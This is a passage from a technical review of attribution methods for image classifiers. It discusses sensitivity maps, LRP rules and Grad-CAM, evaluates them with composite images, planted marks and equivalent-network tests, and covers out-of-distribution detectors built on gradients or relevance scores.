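| Deconvolution | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| LRP-ε | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.005 |
| LRP preset | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

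These results do not show a consistent difference between pointwise methods and whole-network propagation methods. By SSIM, deconvolution maps changed more than sensitivity maps in all three comparisons, while LRP-ε maps changed less. But Adebayo and colleagues treat their version of LRP-ε as equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks, so its smaller changes are little evidence about the effect of replacing the derivative with a different propagation rule. The LRP preset, which combines several rules and favours positive contributions, had the lowest SSIM of the four methods for the ImageNet network but the highest rank correlation.

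The constant $c_2$ helps explain how two maps can have a high SSIM even when their rankings are unrelated. If two windows contain unrelated noise with the same average and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their covariance is zero and SSIM reduces to $c_2 / (2\sigma^2 + c_2)$. With the usual $c_2$ of 0.0009 for maps scaled from 0 to 1, this is 0.04 if $\sigma$ is 0.1, but 0.82 if $\sigma$ is 0.01. Fashion-MNIST images have wide black margins, so some of the similarity may come from areas where both maps are nearly blank.

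Similarity between the two networks' maps is not evidence that the maps are faithful. The MNIST network's map explains the score for a digit and the Fashion-MNIST network's map the score for a garment, so faithful maps must differ if the two scores depend on different pixels. Guided backpropagation had an SSIM of 0.80 to 0.82 in all three comparisons, as expected from a method that largely recovers the image whatever the network has learned. Low similarity isn't evidence of faithfulness either, because two maps of pure noise also differ.

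The comparison also lacks a control for ordinary variation between networks. Woerl and colleagues found that gradients disagree strongly even between networks that differ only in their random starting weights, so sensitivity maps from two Fashion-MNIST networks might also have a low rank correlation. Another experiment by Adebayo and colleagues gives a rough idea of the SSIM to expect within one domain. They compared maps for the same training image from two birds-and-dogs networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with the wrong label. SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods.

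The low values for deconvolution and the LRP preset on the ImageNet network could come from its architecture, its training data or both, because that network was VGG-16, while the other three had five convolutional and three fully connected layers. One could extend this design to test faithfulness by covering each region of an image, recording how the score changes in each network, and checking whether the maps differ where the score changes differ.

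### A study with 54 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people can use attributions to recognise a defective classifier. They asked 54 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then answered on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The heatmaps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, so the study did not test how people use deconvolution or LRP maps.

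In the out-of-distribution condition, a normally trained classifier received breeds absent from its training data. Participants advised against selling the classifier, but mainly because its predicted labels were wrong. The type of heatmap made no statistically significant difference.

Participants were less certain about rejecting a classifier that had learned to recognise breeds by their backgrounds than they were when the labels were wrong. The median ratings were 2 for the gradient, 2 for SmoothGrad and 3 for integrated gradients, and some people still recommended the classifier. Most participants did notice the problem in the maps, saying that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected.

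Most people can tell a pug from a Saint Bernard, but Adebayo and colleagues point out that participants might rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about. The result therefore may not apply to someone who needs a classifier because they cannot judge the images themselves.

### Two networks that compute the same function

The networks in the Fashion-MNIST comparison compute different functions, so no one knows how much their maps should differ. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, removed this uncertainty by building two networks that always give the same output for the same picture. They trained the first on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second receives the same digits with a constant $m$ added to every image. To cancel the shift, its first-layer biases change from $b$ to $b - w^\top m$, so that

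$$w^\top (x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b$$

Everything after this step is identical in the two networks, including the derivatives with respect to the input. In the main experiment, $m$ was −1 for every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0. Both networks were 98.3 percent accurate.

The gradient and guided backpropagation each gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient × input and LRP each gave different ones. Kindermans and colleagues group deconvolution with guided backpropagation but do not show its maps. Deconvolution's formula also gives identical maps, since the two networks share all their weights.

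Suppose a single neuron computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$. For a white first pixel and a black second pixel, the input is (1, 0) and the output is 1. Subtracting 1 from each pixel shifts the input to (0, −1). With a bias of −1 to offset the shift, the output is still $0 + 2 - 1 = 1$.

| Method | Original input (1, 0) | Shifted input (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity map | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
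| Deconvolution | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |
| Gradient × input | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| z+ rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| LRP with pixel limits | (0.33, 0.67) | (0.33, 0.67) |

The z+ rule moves all the relevance from the white pixel to the black one, although the picture and the output are the same. The z+ rule and gradient × input fail the test, while the sensitivity map, which came last in the 2015 experiment, passes it. This reverses the ranking that the 2015 experiment would suggest.

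The last row of the table uses the first-layer rule that takes account of the lowest and highest possible pixel values, $l_i$ and $h_i$. It shares relevance in proportion to

$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$$

where $w_{ij}^+$ and $w_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. If a constant shifts the pixel value and both limits, its effects cancel. The shift doesn't reach the higher layers, so LRP passes the test if it uses this rule in the first layer and the user updates the limits. The failure belongs to particular first-layer rules, not to layer-wise propagation as such.

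Kindermans and colleagues call the changed maps misleading, but one can also argue that they correctly reflect a changed baseline. Gradient × input and the z+ rule measure contributions relative to zero, which means black in the first network and white in the second. In the example, setting the black pixel of the shifted input to zero turns it white and lowers the output from 1 to 0, as the z+ map indicates. The map still misleads a reader who sees only the picture and doesn't know what zero stands for.

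Passing the test doesn't establish faithfulness either, since a map that never changes would also pass. The test also doesn't involve unfamiliar inputs in the usual sense, because the second network's biases compensate for the shift in the images and its hidden neurons respond exactly as the first network's do. The result shows that a map can depend on how software encodes an image even when the network's behaviour doesn't.

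### Marks that carry no information

In another experiment, Kindermans and colleagues used a checkerboard as the constant $m$, adding it to every digit and adjusting the network's biases to cancel it. A pattern present in every image cannot help the network distinguish digits, yet the checkerboard appeared in the maps from gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP. A black baseline had protected integrated gradients from the uniform shift, but it didn't protect them from the checkerboard. A constant shift doesn't change the gradient, so it cannot add the checkerboard to a sensitivity map.

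They then chose the mark to produce a particular heatmap. For a target heatmap $\hat s$ and a digit $x$, the required shift is

$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\partial f / \partial x} - x$$

with the division done pixel by pixel. Multiplying the new input $x + m$ by the gradient then gives exactly $\hat s$. The researchers used a drawing of a cat as the target and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP all showed the cat as part of the explanation for a digit.

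SmoothGrad doesn't help, because averaging over noisy copies of the input keeps whatever the underlying method adds from the pixel values. PatternAttribution uses the covariance of the data to estimate the direction in which they vary. None of the shifts affected it, because adding a constant to the data doesn't change their covariance.

### Composite images

A composite image joins several photographs, usually in a two-by-two grid. If only some of them show a cat, the evidence for "cat" should lie in those photographs. The composite is unlike a typical training image, but the test doesn't require covering or scrambling any part of it.

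*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021), first titled *Who Explains the Explanation?*, uses two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. The Focus score is the share of the positive relevance that falls on the two target photographs. A random map scores about 0.5.

They tested LRP, using the z+ rule in most convolutional layers, the ε rule in the fully connected layers and the rule with pixel limits in the first layer. They also tested Grad-CAM, which uses class gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer. The table shows part of their results. The MIT67 rows are the closest in content to the 2015 experiment, because MIT67 contains indoor scenes and its networks were pretrained on a later version of MIT Places.

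| Images and network | LRP | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats, VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| MIT67, AlexNet | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| MIT67, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| MIT67, ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

LRP outscored SmoothGrad and integrated gradients in every case, which fits the 2015 ranking. Its lead was smallest on indoor scenes with VGG-16, while scores on the same kind of image were high with ResNet-18. Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that LRP works best on accurate networks. They did not test plain sensitivity maps or deconvolution.

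A faithful map can still get a low Focus score. As with the empty street in the scooter photograph, the derivative can be large on a dog because changing the dog would raise the score for "cat". A SmoothGrad map that highlights the dog would then correctly show where the "cat" score is sensitive.

A photograph of one class may also contain features that the network uses as evidence for another class. In one composite, the Grad-CAM map for "peacock" highlighted the round patch on an iguana's jaw, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. The indoor scenes in MIT67 share furniture and walls, so this could happen more often with that dataset and lower the scores of faithful methods.

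Composites are more unusual inputs for a network's upper layers than for its lower ones. Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that their composites stay mostly within the training distribution, because a neuron in a lower convolutional layer receives input from only a small area and only the borders between photographs look unusual. Upper layers, however, combine features from four photographs that the network would normally process separately. Composites therefore test the upper layers on an unusual mixture, but they are a poor test of how lower layers respond to blur, noise or an unfamiliar camera.

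### Removing the influence of the other photographs

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) uses composites of four ImageNet photographs, each of which the network had classified on its own with at least 99 percent confidence. The localisation score is the share of positive attribution inside the target photograph, so a uniform attribution map scores 0.25.

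In the ordinary version of the test, the whole composite can influence every class score. Sensitivity maps, gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did poorly at the pixel level, with positive attribution almost as likely to fall outside the target photograph as inside it. When the researchers explained only the last part of the network, using the final convolutional layer's activations as input, gradient × input and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM.

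To find out which errors came from the attribution method, Rao and colleagues also built a version called DiFull. It passes the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classifier, so the other photographs cannot affect the target's score and any attribution to them is wrong. The gradient-based methods were almost perfect, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM often highlighted a second photograph of the target's class.

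DiFull can prove that an attribution is unfaithful, but it cannot show which pixels inside the target photograph matter. It also removes the unfamiliar part of the input, since each set of convolutional layers receives one ordinary photograph, so the success of sensitivity maps in DiFull doesn't show that they work on out-of-distribution inputs. A variant, DiPart, keeps the composite whole in the convolutional layers but gives each photograph its own classifier. A photograph can then affect its neighbour's score only near their shared border. DiPart's results were similar to DiFull's.

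### How much of the failure is noise

Rao and colleagues found that blurring noisy pixel-level maps could recover much of their information about the class. They averaged each gradient × input or integrated gradients map over neighbouring pixels, giving closer ones more weight. On VGG-11, wider blurs improved localisation. With the widest, 257 pixels across, integrated gradients localised better than Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM had to explain only the last part of the network.

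This works because gradient × input is additive. Large positive and negative values at neighbouring pixels can cancel and still sum to a sensible contribution for the region. The derivatives at a single point therefore still contained information about where the evidence was, at least on these composites.

The sensitivity maps in the 2015 experiment could not benefit from such cancellation, because their signs were removed before the pixels in each region were summed. This strengthens the suspicion that the missing signs contributed to their poor result. But keeping the signs might not have been enough with regions of 9 by 9 pixels. On VGG-11, Rao and colleagues measured how closely the localisation scores of gradient × input followed those of Grad-CAM across images. The rank correlation was 0.27 without blurring, 0.28 with a blur 9 pixels wide and 0.49 with a blur 65 pixels wide.

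The effect of blurring also depends on the architecture. On ResNet-18, it improved integrated gradients but did little for gradient × input. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which centres the activations around zero and so makes the signs of individual contributions less meaningful. They tested this on a VGG-11 network with batch normalisation, and blurring again did not systematically improve gradient × input.

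### The LRP rule decides the result

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) added LRP to the methods from the 2022 study and extended the tests to seven networks. They used almost the same combination of LRP rules as Arias-Duart and colleagues. Of the methods that attribute to pixels by a backward pass, only LRP localised well on ordinary composites. It also did well at the middle and final layers.

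They then replaced the z+ rule with LRP-γ and varied $\gamma$, which sets how strongly the rule favours positive contributions. LRP localised poorly with values from 0 to 0.01, particularly at the pixel level, but did well with larger values, including the commonly used 0.25. LRP is a whole-network propagation method for every positive $\gamma$, so replacing the derivative with another rule is not enough unless that rule favours positive contributions fairly strongly.

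Rao and colleagues' explanation is that suppressing negative contributions preserves the signs from the top of the network. At the final convolutional layer, LRP already assigns positive relevance mostly to the right photograph. If the lower layers pass on only positive shares, the pixels keep this pattern, and the good pixel-level score largely reflects the one at the final layer. The map then leaves out the negative contributions from the layers between the final convolutional layer and the pixels.

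This agrees with Sixt and colleagues' finding that, under mixed LRP rules, the upper layers determine how strongly each part of an image is highlighted but hardly change the fine pattern within each part. A composite test measures only whether the method highlights the right part. LRP's high scores are therefore good evidence that some versions can find the right quarter of an unfamiliar image, but weak evidence about which pixels matter within that quarter.

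The z+ rule can fail even in DiFull, which should be easy for a method. The 2023 study inserted a pair of neurons that cancel each other, as in the earlier two-input example, but fed them activations from the disconnected photographs. The network's function stayed the same, yet the rule shifted almost all the relevance to photographs that could not affect the score. Ordinary training may not produce such a network, but a high localisation score on one network does not guarantee faithfulness on another.

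### Adding negative relevance to the score

The localisation and Focus scores exclude negative relevance, so they cannot show whether a method identifies evidence against a class. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) counts negative relevance as correct on the other photographs and as an error on the target photographs. One of its measures, specificity, is the share of relevance on the other photographs that is negative.

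On ImageNet composites, they recommend LRP and SHAP, but no method did well on every measure. The highest average specificity for ResNet-50 was below 0.6, and guessing scores 0.5. Methods that assign mostly positive relevance can score well on Focus but badly on specificity, so LRP's lead on Focus is not enough to judge it by.

Composite tests rank methods fairly consistently from image to image. Fresz and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha values between 0.49 and 0.85 across their measures on ImageNet, far above the 0.13 in one of Tomsett and colleagues' deletion tests. But consistency does not make a score valid. Fresz and colleagues note that a method that assigned all its relevance to a single pixel would get a perfect score if that pixel lay in the correct photograph.

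### Planted backgrounds and watermarks

Researchers can also set the correct answer in advance by planting a feature in the training images. Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird against a photograph of the sky and every dog against one of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified the empty backgrounds with 97 percent accuracy, confirming that it had learned to use them. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that gave all the importance to the background.

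SSIM with the ideal heatmap was 0.62 for sensitivity maps, 0.60 for deconvolution, 0.65 for LRP-ε and 0.69 for the LRP preset. A random map would score almost zero, so all three kinds of method pointed to the background, with only small differences between them. The images followed the same pattern as the training data. Sensitivity maps therefore did fairly well under familiar conditions, but the experiment did not test them on a new domain.

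Adebayo and colleagues used a second reference, which weighted the ideal heatmap by the method's own map of the empty background. The same four methods scored between 0.83 and 0.85 against it. This comparison mainly measures whether a method's maps are consistent with each other, although an empty background is somewhat unlike the network's training images, which always had an animal in front. A bamboo forest also contains many edges, so an edge detector could highlight parts of it without using the network.

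*Feature salience* (2026) compares networks trained on images with watermarks to networks trained on images without them, and tests both groups on both kinds of image. Testing the second group on watermarked images is closer to an out-of-distribution test, because the watermark is a new feature in a known place and played no part in how those networks learned the task. The study covers deconvolution, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, along with two baselines that do not use the network. It concludes that the explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task.

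That conclusion is a strong reason not to read a heatmap as a list of informative features, but it doesn't by itself prove the maps unfaithful. A network that has never seen a watermark may still react to its edges, just as a classifier can react to static. In that case, a faithful heatmap should highlight the mark. If the same photograph gets different class scores with and without the watermark, the mark has an effect. If the scores are the same, the mark may have no effect, or its effects could cancel out.

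Martinez Seras, Del Ser and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks*, also planted artefacts in images and found that their maps highlighted the artefacts as expected. But these maps explain why a detector flags an image as out-of-distribution, not why a classifier assigns it a class. A watermark can be the main reason the detector flags an image and have no influence on the class score, so a map that is correct for the detector can be wrong for the classifier.

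## How gradients and relevance scores shift on out-of-distribution inputs

Composite images and planted marks show how attributions behave on inputs that researchers built for a test. Out-of-distribution detectors provide evidence on a wider range of images. These detectors flag unfamiliar inputs for a person to check, and some do so by looking for unusual gradients or LRP relevance scores. If such a detector succeeds, these values must differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

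### Two measures of detection

A detector gives every input a score, which should be higher for out-of-distribution inputs. Its AUROC is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a lower value means that in-distribution inputs tend to score higher.

The false-positive rate at 95 percent detection (FPR95) is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. "Detection" here refers to the familiar inputs, which this convention treats as the positives.

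Two sets of scores can have the same AUROC but very different FPR95. Suppose 90 percent of the unfamiliar images score above every familiar image and the other 10 percent score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.90 and the FPR95 is 10 percent. If every unfamiliar image instead scores above exactly 90 percent of the familiar ones, the AUROC is still 0.90, but the FPR95 is 100 percent because all the unfamiliar images fall below the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images.

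### Gradients inside the network

*GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined the derivatives of a class score with respect to a network's internal feature maps instead of the input pixels. A feature map holds the activations of one filter, or channel, at all positions. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, far fewer of these derivatives were exactly zero on out-of-distribution images than on in-distribution ones, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. The average derivatives of the channels also included more outliers on out-of-distribution images.

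They turned each observation into a detector. GAIA-Z computes the share of non-zero derivatives in each channel $k$ of each layer $l$, then combines the shares into one score:

$$s_{kl} = \frac{\text{number of non-zero derivatives}}{\text{number of positions}}, \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{\sum_{k,l} s_{kl}^2}$$

GAIA-A uses channel averages, which also serve as the channel weights in Grad-CAM. It splits the backward pass at the network's last feature map. Let $\bar g_{kl}$ be the average derivative of that map with respect to channel $k$ in layer $l$, and $\bar g_{\text{last}}$ the average derivative of the summed log-probabilities of all classes with respect to the last map. The value for each channel is

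$$s_{kl} = \frac{|\bar g_{kl}|}{\sqrt{|\bar g_{\text{last}}|}}$$

and GAIA-A combines these values in the same way. Neither detector needs training data or settings to tune.

The table shows averages over several out-of-distribution datasets, including house numbers, scenes and textures for the CIFAR networks, and plants, scenes and textures for the ImageNet network.

| Training data and network | GAIA-Z AUROC | GAIA-Z FPR95 | GAIA-A AUROC | GAIA-A FPR95 |
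|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.993 | 3.3% | 0.975 | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40 | 0.967 | 18.0% | 0.966 | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.949 | 29.1% | 0.864 | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40 | 0.903 | 38.6% | 0.934 | 36.3% |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 0.869 | 52.9% | 0.919 | 37.4% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, the best earlier detector in the comparison had an FPR95 of 26.4 percent. The results vary a lot with the kind of image. On ImageNet, GAIA-Z accepted 11 percent of the texture images but 71 percent of the scenes from Places.

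How well gradients separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images depends strongly on depth in the network. When Chen and colleagues ran GAIA-Z on one block of the ImageNet network at a time, the AUROC rose from 0.50 in the first block to 0.59, 0.79 and 0.87 in the next three. An AUROC of 0.50 is chance level, so by this measure the first block's gradients didn't distinguish the two kinds of image at all.

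The shift is also smaller in an ordinary attribution, which usually explains only the predicted class, than in GAIA-A's main results, which combine all classes. When GAIA-A used only the predicted class, its AUROC on ImageNet fell from 0.919 to 0.781 and its FPR95 rose from 37 to 71 percent.

### Does the theory explain the missing zeros?

Chen and colleagues base their explanation on a Taylor expansion of the class score. If the derivative with respect to a feature is zero throughout the analysis, every term containing that feature vanishes, so the feature gets zero attribution. They infer that a network with an uncertain prediction for an unfamiliar image assigns importance to many features that should have none.

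The proof doesn't support that inference, because it shows what follows from a zero derivative but not why unfamiliar images should produce fewer zero derivatives. It also requires the derivative to be zero throughout, while the detector checks it at a single point. In the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the derivative at $x = 2$ is zero although the feature matters.

A simpler explanation is that unfamiliar images activate more of the neurons in later layers, which would leave fewer features with a derivative of exactly zero. When a feature in a ReLU network has a zero derivative, the reason is usually that every path from it to the class score passes through an inactive neuron. Suppose a feature feeds four neurons, each active with probability 0.2 independently of the others. All four are inactive with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. If each neuron's probability of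 being active rises to 0.4, this falls to $0.6^4 \approx 0.13$. The same explanation could account for the poor result in the first block, where each feature has so many paths to the class score that almost every feature has an active one, whatever the image.

On this account, the gradient correctly reports which paths are active. The network has changed its behaviour, and the attribution has changed with it.

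Chen and colleagues report that GAIA performs worse on vision transformers, and suggest that their position encoding makes attribution difficult. Another likely reason, at least for GAIA-Z, is that vision transformers normally use GELU, whose derivative is almost never exactly zero.

### Gradients or confidence?

A gradient-based detector can succeed without the gradient adding anything. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) studied detectors that take derivatives with respect to the network's weights instead of its features. One of these, GradNorm, uses the last layer's weights. For $C$ classes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ and activations $h$ entering the last layer, its score works out to

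$$\|h\|_1 \sum_{k=1}^{C} \left| \frac{1}{C} - p_k \right|$$

up to a constant. The two factors are the total size of the activations and the distance of the probabilities from an even split, and an ordinary forward pass supplies both. On six pairs of datasets drawn from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.906. The second factor alone reached 0.935, though results varied considerably between pairs.

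If an unfamiliar image halves a class score and every relevance score with it, the change is detectable, but the ranking of the features stays the same.

Confidence explains only part of GAIA-A's success. Chen and colleagues still got an AUROC of 0.846 on ImageNet when they used only the derivatives between the inner layers and the last feature map, without any class probabilities. The gradients inside the network therefore also changed on out-of-distribution inputs.

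### Relevance in the last layer

Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025), in *NERO*, built a detector for endoscopy images from LRP-0 relevance. They propagate relevance through just one layer, from the class outputs to the neurons below. Neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and receives

$$r_j = \sum_c \frac{a_j w_{jc}}{\sum_{k \ge 0} a_k w_{kc}}\, \hat y_c$$

where $\hat y_c$ is the network's output for class $c$. The bias counts as an extra neuron with $a_0 = 1$ and $w_{0c} = b_c$, so it receives relevance of its own, $r_\beta$, which most implementations of LRP would simply lose.

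The detector reduces the relevances $r$ of the ordinary neurons to their main directions of variation, using principal component analysis, and measures the distance to the average $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data. It then adds the bias relevance and multiplies by the activations of the neurons with the least relevance:

$$S(x) = \Big( \min_c \|\tilde r(x) - \mu_c\| + \lambda\, |r_\beta(x)| \Big) \sum_{j \in B} |\hat a_j|$$

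Here $\tilde r$ is the reduced vector, $B$ is the set of least relevant neurons and $\hat a_j$ are their normalised activations. The weight $\lambda$ gives the distance and the bias relevance equal influence on average over the training data.

On Kvasir-v2, the familiar classes were three healthy landmarks of the digestive tract, and the unfamiliar images came from the dataset's other five classes. The detector's FPR95 was 28.84 percent with ResNet-18 and 18.96 percent with DeiT, a vision transformer, the lowest among the eleven detectors compared for each network. On GastroVision, a larger set of endoscopy classes, the detector still accepted about three quarters of the unfamiliar images with either network.

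Like NERO, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance measures distances to class averages, but it uses activations instead of relevance. On Kvasir-v2, NERO had a higher AUROC than this detector with ResNet-18 (0.908 against 0.841) and a slightly lower one with DeiT (0.927 against 0.945). NERO's score also includes activations, so these differences may not come from relevance alone.

These results provide little evidence about how relevance propagates through a whole network. A single linear layer has no ReLUs that a propagation rule could treat differently from the derivative, and LRP-0 would equal gradient × input even if it continued to the pixels. The results do show that relevance near the output can shift enough to be useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

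### Why biases may take a larger share

Chhetri and colleagues found that the bias relevance separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but did not explain why. The weaker signals that Kang and colleagues found in later layers may be part of the reason. Kang and colleagues tested a four-layer network on digits and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 photographs. The product of a layer's weights and its input features shrank as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. Trained weights respond mainly to a few directions that the features of familiar images share, and the features of unfamiliar images lay increasingly outside those directions.

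For example, suppose a neuron has two input features, weights (3, 0) and a bias of 1. A familiar image produces the features (3, 0), so the signal, which is the weighted sum of the features, is 9, and adding the bias gives 10. An unfamiliar image produces (1, 2.83), a vector of the same length that lies mostly along the second feature, which has zero weight. The signal is then 3, and adding the bias gives 4.

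| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from the features | 9 | 3 |
| Bias | 1 | 1 |
| Bias's share of the sum | 10% | 25% |
| Bias relevance if LRP starts from the sum | 1 | 1 |
| Bias relevance if LRP starts from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The bias's share of the relevance rises in the example, but its absolute relevance rises only in the last row. This distinction matters for NERO because if $\hat y_c$ is the class score before the softmax, it equals the denominator of the formula and the two cancel. The bias relevance is then $\sum_c b_c$ for every image, so it can't help a detector. It can help only if $\hat y_c$ is some other output, such as a probability.

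Bias relevance can also be large because the feature contributions and the bias nearly cancel. If the features contribute −0.9 and the bias contributes 1, the sum is 0.1 and the bias's share is 1,000 percent. LRP-ε was designed to dampen this instability, which can occur on in-distribution images too.

These losses compound across layers. If all biases are positive and absorb 10 percent of the relevance in each of three layers, 73 percent of the score reaches the pixels. At 25 percent per layer, only 42 percent does. The rule that Samek and colleagues print leaves the bias out of the denominator, which hides the loss by assigning all the relevance to the features. In the example, this overstates the features' contribution by 11 percent for the familiar image and by 33 percent for the unfamiliar one. The map still adds up to the score, but it includes the biases' contribution in the pixels'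 relevance.

The bias's share doesn't grow on every unfamiliar input. *Exactness at Inference* limits its claim about the drift towards a constant to settings such as classifiers with a softmax or networks with normalisation layers, and notes that regression networks without either can produce ever larger outputs. A larger signal would shrink the bias's share. Weaker signals are also compatible with the denser gradients in GAIA, because an unfamiliar image could activate many neurons slightly where a familiar one activates a few strongly.

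### Gradients and relevance on the same data

A fair comparison of the methods must keep the detector fixed and change only the attribution. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* with a detector called PCX. PCX propagates relevance from the class score to an inner layer and sums it for each channel. For each class, it then models the relevance patterns in the training data as a mixture of Gaussians. It classifies a new image as unusual if the image's pattern is unlikely under the model for its class.

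The tests of the attribution methods used ImageNet networks, where the detector had to recognise images from closely related classes as outliers. A separate deletion test switched off the channels most relevant to the typical pattern of a class and measured how much the class score fell, so a larger fall is better. All results are averages over several layers.

| Method | Outlier AUROC: VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet | Deletion score: VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet |
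|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 0.709, 0.788, 0.828 | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 |
| Gradient × input | 0.704, 0.783, 0.729 | 12.2, 14.2, 6.7 |
| LRP with mixed rules | 0.656, 0.733, 0.682 | 12.6, 13.6, 7.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.662, 0.748, 0.735 | 12.0, 13.0, 6.0 |
| Largest activation | 0.543, 0.577, 0.573 | 11.9, 12.5, 6.3 |

LRP-ε and gradient × input gave almost the same results on VGG and ResNet, as expected for ReLU networks. They differed on EfficientNet, which uses a smooth activation function. The mixed LRP rules separated the classes less well than LRP-ε on all three networks, which fits the finding by Sixt and colleagues that rules favouring positive contributions lose information about the class. But the networks had learned all these classes, so the test measures how class-specific the attributions are, not how they respond to unfamiliar data.

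Dreyer and colleagues also tested PCX on unfamiliar images, using LRP-ε relevance from the last convolutional layer. For networks trained on bird photographs, PCX distinguished birds from scenes, textures and other objects with an average AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.920 for a detector that uses only softmax confidence. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a detector based on class scores did slightly better than PCX.

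Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 40 detectors, including GAIA-A and PCX, in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using only photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested whether the detectors flagged photographs that had either. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over 25 training runs. "Lesion-like" colours are red for ink, and red, orange or yellow for charts.

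| Network and detector | Ink, lesion-like | Ink, other colours | Charts, lesion-like | Charts, other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, GAIA-A | 0.689 | 0.656 | 0.506 | 0.477 |
| ResNet-18, PCX | 0.756 | 0.648 | 0.952 | 0.945 |
| VGG-16, GAIA-A | 0.489 | 0.349 | 0.428 | 0.423 |
| VGG-16, PCX | 0.783 | 0.632 | 0.712 | 0.710 |
| ViT-B/32, GAIA-A | 0.348 | 0.312 | 0.342 | 0.372 |
| ViT-B/32, PCX | 0.605 | 0.568 | 0.558 | 0.555 |

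PCX uses statistics from the training data, and Anthony and colleagues chose its best layer for each type of mark. GAIA-A has neither advantage, so PCX's lead over GAIA-A doesn't show that relevance changes more than gradients do.

Some of GAIA-A's AUROC values are far below 0.5. Reversing the detector's scores would turn an AUROC of 0.312 into 0.688, so the gradients did change, but in the opposite direction from the one GAIA-A relies on. Noisier or larger gradients are therefore not a general sign of unfamiliar inputs.

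Anthony and colleagues also found that most detectors miss more marks when the marks differ in colour from the lesions. Yet the network's accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on photographs with purple ink than on familiar ones. How easily an input can be detected is therefore a poor guide to how much it disrupts the network.

### A change is not an error

Both gradients and LRP relevance scores shift on out-of-distribution inputs. The evidence for a shift in relevance is strongest for LRP-0 and LRP-ε, the rules closest to the gradient. For rules that favour positive contributions, the outlier test on ImageNet shows a smaller difference between known classes, which could mean either that these rules are more robust or that they are less sensitive to the network's decision.

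The shifted attributions may still be correct. In the earlier two-input network, a detector could easily pick up the jump in the gradient between two nearby points, even though the gradient is correct at both.

Dreyer and colleagues' results show the difference between detection and faithfulness most directly. On VGG, the mixed LRP rules had the best deletion score but were worse than LRP-ε at separating outliers. The largest activation was only slightly worse than LRP-ε in the deletion test, 11.9 against 12.2, but barely better than guessing at finding outliers. The deletion test used familiar images, so the relationship could differ on unfamiliar ones. One could check by giving each out-of-distribution image a detection score and measuring how far its attribution beats a random ranking in a deletion test. If larger shifts go with smaller margins, the shift would be a sign of lost faithfulness.

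### Why a shifted map can look normal

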